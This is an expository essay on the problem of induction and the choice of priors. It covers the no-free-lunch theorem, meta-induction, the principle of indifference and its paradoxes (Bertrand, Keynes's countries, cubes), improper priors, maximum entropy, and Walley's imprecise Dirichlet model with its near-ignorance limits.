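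Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this brings back the equal prior at a higher level. He illustrates this with draws of a ball: if every chance p of drawing a white ball is equally probable, the average chance is 1/2. The illustration works for only one draw, because over a whole sequence an agent that spreads its probability evenly over p follows Laplace's rule and so learns. But Schurz is right about Wolpert's average, which covers all priors over complete sequences. For every prior that gives WWW a probability of 0.9, another gives WWB a probability of 0.9, so the average gives every sequence the same probability.

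A weaker result holds even without any such weighting, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept it. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to expect some patterns more than others, and no bias suits every world. This limits what anyone can prove, but it doesn't make all biases equally good.

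Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. We can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model. For example, one method takes a list of N rules and picks the one that made the fewest errors on n examples. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

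√(ln N / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019, or two percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors, ends up equally close to the worst rule on the list. This gives someone who trusts her list a good reason to prefer the first method. If the outputs were random, all 1,000 rules would be wrong about half the time, and the best would be little better than the worst. The guarantee is therefore compatible with Wolpert's theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the guarantee does not justify the list itself, and so doesn't answer Hume.

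### Copying whatever has worked

Schurz hopes to do better with *meta-induction*, which applies induction to methods of prediction. The post *[LINK] A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume’s Problem of Induction* quotes his description of the simplest version, which predicts whatever the most successful method so far predicts. Suppose method A is right only on odd-numbered draws and method B only on even-numbered ones. Someone who copies the more successful method, and copies B when they are tied, will be wrong every time, though each method is right half the time. More refined versions combine the predictions of several methods, weighted by their success. In the long run, Schurz's preferred version does at least as well as the best method whose predictions it can use, and this can be proved without assuming anything about the world.

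This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Under an equal prior over infinite sequences, every fixed way of guessing will almost certainly be right half the time, so meta-induction has no inferior methods to beat. Schurz points out that meta-induction does beat inferior methods in uncountably many sequences. Together these sequences have probability zero under the equal prior, but he thinks it is wrong to exclude them from the start. He concedes that meta-induction has a small disadvantage in the short run, because identifying which methods work takes time.

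Given this guarantee, Schurz uses experience to justify ordinary induction. Scientific methods have predicted better than their rivals so far, so a meta-inductivist will keep using them. Wolpert accepts that meta-induction is a free lunch but doubts that it justifies science as people practise it, since scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every observation. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that people keep inventing new methods, so the guarantee would have to hold for a growing list of them. The guarantee is also only that meta-induction will match the best available method, so if every method begins to fail, meta-induction will fail too.

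### What each alternative assumes

Anyone who rejects the equal prior over sequences must choose another prior, and Hume's question applies to any replacement. An agent with an exchangeable prior assumes that the order of the draws doesn't matter. The balls it has seen are then a fair guide to those it hasn't, which is close to what Hume said we could not establish.

A prior that favours simple worlds, such as Solomonoff's, assumes less about the kind of pattern. "Always white" is shorter than "white for ten draws, then black", which must specify a number and a second colour. If that takes eight more bits, the first hypothesis remains 256 times as probable as the second after ten whites. Solomonoff induction can also be used to learn that colours alternate, which no exchangeable prior allows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as proof that general learning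 is possible if we assume only that the environment has some structure. Wolpert answers that such arguments simply assume a particular prior. He is right that simplicity is an assumption, and no theorem shows that the world is more likely to be simple.

A defender can still argue that betting on regularity risks little. Suppose there are 1,000 draws, and for each one an agent loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to the color drawn. With an equal prior over sequences, it loses exactly 1,000 bits whatever happens. With Laplace's rule, it loses only about 10 bits if every ball is white, and never more than 1,005. Averaged over all sequences with equal weight, Laplace's rule loses about 4 bits more than the equal prior. Using it therefore risks at most about 5 extra bits and can save about 990.

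This is a good reason not to rely entirely on the equal prior, but it doesn't show which regularities the agent should favour. If the agent gave half its prior to one bizarre sequence of 1,000 colours and divided the other half equally among all the sequences, it could never lose more than one bit more than with the equal prior, and it would save 999 bits if that sequence came up. The argument supports favouring "white until the 500th draw, then black" as much as "always white".

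Some people accept an inductive bias without proof. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the mathematics of machine learning, concludes that learning is possible only if we exclude certain artificial cases. Others hope to replace one large assumption about nature with many small ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to infer from this that they all need the same one. Someone drawing balls from a bag may rely on what she knows about how people fill bags, and a doctor on what she knows about drugs.

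This better describes how people reason, and it replaces Hume's circle with a regress, since each local assumption needs support from earlier inferences that have their own assumptions. A general procedure for choosing assumptions doesn't stop the regress, because the choice of procedure also needs a justification, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues. The equal prior is no better justified. Someone who still gives the next ball a probability of 1/2 of being white after drawing a million white balls assumes that the balls' colours are unconnected, and neither she nor her opponents can prove their assumption from logic or experience.

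## Which worlds are counted as equal

Carnap's two methods both assign equal probabilities, one to sequences and the other to counts, but they give different predictions for the next ball. An agent that wants to give every world the same prior therefore has to decide what to count as a world.

### The principle of indifference

According to the *principle of indifference*, an agent with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give both the same probability. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921. Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, points out that Keynes used the name for three different principles, including an older rule of Bernoulli's about alternatives that we have no known reason to choose between.

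The best argument for the principle is that treating possibilities differently requires a reason. Suppose a contestant has no information about which of three doors hides a car, but gives door 1 a probability of 1/2 and doors 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each. Any reason she gives for favouring door 1 applies equally well to the others. Jaynes turned this into a short proof. If swapping the numbers on two doors leaves her information unchanged, it should leave her probabilities unchanged too, which is possible only if the two doors have equal probabilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, considers the underlying idea almost a platitude.

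*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* separates two versions of the principle of indifference. The stronger one requires an agent without evidence to give the same probability to every possibility it recognizes. The weaker one requires equal probabilities for two possibilities only when the evidence is symmetric between them, and doesn't assume that having no evidence counts as having symmetric evidence.

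Scientists once used the principle of indifference to get precise numbers from very little information. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, describes how Daniel Bernoulli argued in the 1730s that the planets' orbits could not have lined up by chance. All six known planets orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the Sun's equator, and the angle could have been anything up to 90 degrees. Bernoulli treated all angles as equally probable and the planets as independent, and got (1/12)^6, or about 3 in 10 million. If he had instead treated all *directions* in space as equally probable for the axis of each orbit, each planet's chance would have been only 0.0086, because few directions are close to any given one. His answer would then have been almost a million times smaller. He would have rejected chance either way, but some conclusions do depend on which possibilities are treated as equally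 probable.

### Countries, cubes and chords

Keynes imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we know nothing else, the principle of indifference gives France a probability of 1/3. But if we list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, it gives France 1/2.

We can't always use the most detailed list, because continuous quantities don't have one. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges between 0 and 1 centimetre. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1/2 centimetre?

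| Quantity treated as uniform | Its range | Its value when the edge is 1/2 | Probability that the edge is at most 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes, and every cube with an edge of at most 1/2 has a face area of at most 1/4 and a volume of at most 1/8. The choice of row also affects the agent's beliefs after it gets evidence. If a rough measurement favours a small cube by 3 to 1, the probability of a small cube becomes 0.75, 0.5 or 0.3.

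The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published several paradoxes of this kind in the nineteenth century. In the best known, somebody draws a chord at random across a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if its endpoints are uniform around the circle, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area. (Adlam uses the paradox against indifference about one's own location.)

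Most commentators say that Bertrand's problems are incomplete, and that we need to know which quantity is uniformly distributed before we can solve them. Van Fraassen replies that this gives up the principle of indifference, since its purpose was to supply a prior when such information was missing.

### Whether the principle is to blame

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that these paradoxes don't refute the principle, because the contradiction appears before anyone assigns a probability. The first quarter of the range of face areas contains exactly the cubes with edges of at most 1/2. Suppose the agent has no more reason to believe that the edge is in the lower half of its range than in the upper half. Then the first quarter of the area range is as well supported as the other three together. Suppose the agent also has no more reason to believe that the area is in the first quarter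 than in the second. Then the second quarter is as well supported as the second, third and fourth combined, which is absurd. So the agent must have been wrong to think its evidence was symmetric in both ways.

The argument assumes that if A is as well supported as B, and B as C, then A is as well supported as C. Some critics doubt this. An agent may have no more reason to believe one hypothesis than another because its evidence doesn't allow a comparison. In that case, it is unclear why the two should have equal probabilities. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't tell the agent whether to assign a uniform distribution to the edge, the area or neither. These objections don't refute the principle, but they mean we can't apply it just because we know nothing.

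Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson claim that the Principle of Indifference follows from the more widely accepted Principal Principle, the rule that confidence should match known chances. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes their derivation.

### Infinitely many worlds

If there are infinitely many worlds, they may not be able to have equal probabilities. Suppose there is one world for each whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each has the same positive probability, however small, the total exceeds 1 once enough worlds are included. For example, if each has a probability of one in a million, the first two million have a total probability of 2. If each has probability zero, the total is zero. The probabilities must add up to 1, so no equal prior exists for these worlds.

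This argument depends on *countable additivity*, the assumption that the probabilities of a list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true, even if the list is infinite. De Finetti rejected this assumption. Without it, each number can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1. But this has odd consequences. Suppose Ann and Bob each draw a number independently from such a lottery. Ann sees that hers is seven trillion. Only finitely many numbers are that low, so she is certain that Bob's is higher. Bob looks at his own and, for the same reason, is certain that Ann's is higher. Both could have predicted before looking that they would disagree in this way.

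Statisticians often use an *improper prior* instead, which gives every value the same weight c, even though the weights add up to infinity. Suppose an experimenter measures an effect as 5, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If she gives equal weight to every size of effect, from minus infinity to infinity, her posterior is a normal distribution centred on 5. The value of c makes no difference, because it cancels when she rescales the posterior to add up to 1.

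It doesn't cancel when she compares models. Suppose she wants to know whether there is any effect. If there is none, the probability density of her measurement is about 1.5 × 10^−6. If there is an effect, she has to average the density over all the sizes the effect might have. With a uniform prior from −L to L, and L much larger than 5, the average is about 1/(2L).

| L | Odds in favour of an effect | Estimated effect, if there is one |
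|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34,000 to 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 340 to 1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 3 | 5 |

She could choose a very large L to avoid ruling anything out, and would then conclude that there is no effect. As L grows without limit, the odds come to favor "no effect" whatever she measures. With an improper prior the average is c, so she can get any odds by choosing c.

### Indifference between problems

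Jaynes hoped to avoid the paradoxes by asking which problems are equivalent instead of which worlds are. If two people have the same information but describe it differently, they should have the same prior. Suppose one measures cubes in centimetres and the other in inches, and neither knows anything about the factory that would make one unit special. Their priors can agree only if the density is proportional to 1/(edge length). This *log-uniform* prior makes an edge length between 1 and 2 as probable as one between 2 and 4.

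If the edge is log-uniform, so are the face area and the volume, and the disagreement between them disappears. Suppose the edges are between 1 and 3 centimetres. The probability that the edge is less than 2 is then

ln 2 / ln 3 = ln 4 / ln 9 = ln 8 / ln 27 ≈ 0.63

where the three fractions come from the edge, the area and the volume. Jaynes also found a single answer to Bertrand's chord problem. Only a uniform distance from the centre gives the same result when somebody moves, turns or resizes the circle, so the probability is 1/2.

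The method doesn't work for the original factory, where edges can be as small as 0, because the log-uniform prior is then improper. If the smallest possible edge is 0.01, the probability of an edge of at most 1/2 is 0.85. If the smallest is a millionth, the probability is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the smallest possible edge approaches 0.

Norton also doubts that changing units leaves the problem exactly the same. Someone who records times in minutes knows her numbers will be one-sixtieth of a colleague's numbers in seconds, so their information is not quite symmetric.

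For some problems, the log-uniform prior gives no single answer even when the range excludes zero. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of water and wine, with at least 1 of each. The probability that at least half is water is 0.27 if the prior is applied to the proportion of water, 0.50 if it is applied to the ratio of wine to water, and 0.73 if it is applied to the proportion of wine. Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that the method fails here. It works for the cube because squaring or cubing a log-uniform quantity gives another log-uniform quantity, but converting a ratio to a proportion also requires addition.

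Jaynes admitted in 1973 that the method doesn't solve the wine problem. He suggested that such problems have too many symmetries for any prior to satisfy. Norton gives an example. Suppose we know only that x is between 0 and 1. We could equally describe it by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²), which are also between 0 and 1. Applying either transformation twice gives x again, so each pair of descriptions is symmetric. The first symmetry makes x as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8, and the second makes it as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. So the probability that x is between 0.4 and 0.8 must be zero. Similar reasoning applies to every other interval, so no prior has both symmetries.

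This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to represent complete ignorance, but people are rarely completely ignorant. Someone who knows that x is the edge of a cube has no reason to treat 1 − √(2x − x²) as being as natural a description as x.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also proposed a method for agents that know something, but not enough to fix their probabilities. The agent should choose the distribution with the greatest *entropy*,

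H = −Σ p ln p

among those that agree with what it knows. Entropy is greatest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one of them is 1, so the method keeps the probabilities as even as the agent's information allows.

If the agent knows only that a die has six faces, it gives each face a probability of 1/6. In Jaynes's standard example, it also knows that the expected value of a roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many distributions have this expected value, but only one of them has the greatest entropy. That distribution gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35, each about 1.45 times the one before.

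The answer still depends on how the agent lists the possibilities. For n possibilities, the entropy equals ln n minus the KL divergence from the equal prior, so maximizing it gives the distribution closest to an equal prior over the agent's original list. For the cubes, this makes the edge uniform if the agent works with edges and the volume uniform if it works with volumes, so the probability of an edge of at most 1/2 is again 1/2 or 1/8, respectively. The agent can measure closeness to some other starting density instead, but then it has to choose that density.

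Maximum entropy can also prevent learning, because an agent that applies it to complete sequences of draws, with no other information, gives every sequence the same prior probability.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton thinks the principle of indifference and the requirement of invariance are both correct. In his view, the paradoxes arise because we insist that a probability distribution must represent ignorance, and philosophers have blamed the wrong assumption.

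If we know nothing about where Keynes's man comes from, we are as ignorant about "France" as about "Ireland", and as ignorant about "France or Ireland" as about either of them. We are also as ignorant about "not France" as about "France". If we had no idea whether a claim was true, and then learned that somebody had accidentally swapped it with its negation, we would have no reason to be more or less confident. Norton concludes that in complete ignorance, every claim that could be true or false gets the same degree of belief, which he calls I.

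*I* can't be a probability. France and Ireland exclude each other, so the probability of "France or Ireland" is the sum of their probabilities. The three probabilities can be equal only if they are all zero, and the same reasoning would make the probability of Great Britain zero too.

Norton's state of ignorance avoids a problem with giving each country 1/3, which makes an agent twice as confident in "France or Ireland" as in "Great Britain". That is a strong opinion for someone who knows nothing. But Norton accepts that Bayesian updating doesn't work on his state of ignorance. The value I isn't a number, so an agent can't multiply it by a likelihood and needs some other way to start learning.

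### Sets of priors

Another way to represent ignorance is to use a set of priors. The probability of a claim is then an interval, as it was for the contestant who didn't know how Monty Hall chose a door. Eva (2019) notes in *Principles of Indifference* that some authors have tried to avoid the paradoxes of indifference this way.

The statistician Peter Walley considered two requirements for an ignorant agent. The agent should treat all outcomes symmetrically, and its probability for an outcome shouldn't depend on how finely it divides the others. Equal priors fail the second requirement, as Keynes's example shows. Walley proved that the only coherent model that satisfies both gives every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible the whole interval from 0 to 1.

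An agent that keeps every possible prior never learns. Suppose it is drawing balls from a bag. One of its priors assigns probability 1 to eleven whites in a row, and another assigns probability 1 to ten whites and then a black. Ten whites are consistent with both, so after seeing them the agent's probability that the next ball is white still ranges from 0 to 1. The same is true after any other sequence of draws, because the set contains a similar pair of priors for each one.

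White objects to such wide intervals with a coin example. An agent has no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. She paints over the heads and tails markings so that the agent can't tell which side is which, then tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so heads and the claim must have the same probability. If the claim had the interval from 0 to 1, heads now gets that interval too, and the same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up. White thinks it absurd to give up a probability of 1/2 for a fair coin, and concludes that the claim should have had a probability of 1/2 from the start.

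A defender of intervals can accept the result. An agent that was 90% sure of the claim should now be 90% sure of heads, because the side facing up connects the claim to the toss. If an agent has no opinion about the claim, it is not so strange that it no longer has one about the toss.

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* allows learning by using a smaller set. Like Laplace's rule, each prior in the set works as though the agent had already seen some imaginary balls. There are s of them, of which a fraction t were white. The agent fixes s but lets t be anything between 0 and 1. After k whites in n draws, the probability of another white is

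(k + st) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the interval for the probability that the next ball is white runs from 0 to 1 before any draws, and from 10/12 to 1 after ten whites in ten draws. Laplace's 11/12 is the midpoint of the second interval. After 60 whites in 100 draws, the interval narrows to 0.59 to 0.61. The interval doesn't change if the agent learns that the bag may also contain red balls, whereas Laplace's rule, extended to three colours, would give 11/13 after ten whites instead of 11/12.

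The agent can learn because it isn't completely ignorant. It has no opinion about which colour will come up first, but it already expects the second ball to match the first. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a match a probability of at least 2/3. A smaller s makes this expectation stronger. With s = 1, the probability of a match is at least 3/4, and after ten white balls the probability that the next is white lies between 10/11 and 1.

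### When near-ignorance fails to learn

The model works when the agent sees each ball perfectly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that even a tiny chance of error in what it sees can stop the agent from learning anything.

Suppose somebody else draws the balls and calls out their colours, and gets each colour wrong with a probability of 1/1,000. The agent knows this error rate exactly. Let θ be the proportion of white balls in the bag. If the caller says "white" ten times, the likelihood is

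P(ten reports of white | θ) = (0.999θ + 0.001(1 − θ))^10

If the bag contains no white balls, the probability of ten reports of white is 10^−30. But some priors in the set assign an even smaller probability to the bag containing more than a tiny share of white balls. With s = 2 and t = 10^−40, for example, the probability that the next ball is white is only about 1.5 × 10^−12 after the ten reports. Other priors in the set have an even smaller t, so the lower end of the interval stays at 0. The upper end is still 1, so the agent has learned nothing about the next ball.

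If the agent had seen the balls itself, the likelihood would have been θ^10, which is exactly zero when θ is zero. Even the prior with t = 10^−40 would then have moved to 10/12.

More generally, suppose an agent wants to estimate a quantity that depends continuously on θ, and the agent's initial range of expected values for it runs from the quantity's minimum to its maximum. If the likelihood is positive wherever the quantity reaches its minimum, and continuous near those points, the lower end of the range never moves. The same condition at the maximum keeps the upper end fixed. A likelihood that is continuous and positive for every θ therefore prevents the agent from learning anything about the quantity.

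For Walley's model with a finite number of possible reports, Piatti and colleagues say exactly when the interval for the next ball shrinks:

- The lower end rises above 0 if and only if the agent has received at least one report that was possible with a white ball and impossible with every other colour.
- The upper end falls below 1 if and only if the agent has received at least one report that was impossible with a white ball.

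If the caller sometimes mistakes white for black but never black for white, a report of "white" raises the lower end, but reports of "black" never reduce the upper end, however many there are. In the main example, doctors want to know how common a disease is and have a test with known error rates. If the test can make both kinds of mistake, the probability that the next person is ill could still be anything from 0 to 1, however many people they test.

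With a single ordinary prior, an error rate of one in 1,000 would hardly matter. Piatti and colleagues conclude that we should judge the size of an error relative to how weak the prior beliefs are. They also suggest excluding the most extreme priors. If the agent requires t to be at least 0.01, ten reports of "white" raise the lower end to about 0.83, almost as high as with perfect observation. But an ignorant agent has no reason to set the limit at 0.01. In practice, people who use Walley's model usually treat their observations as perfect and often get useful results. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify and leave open why it works.
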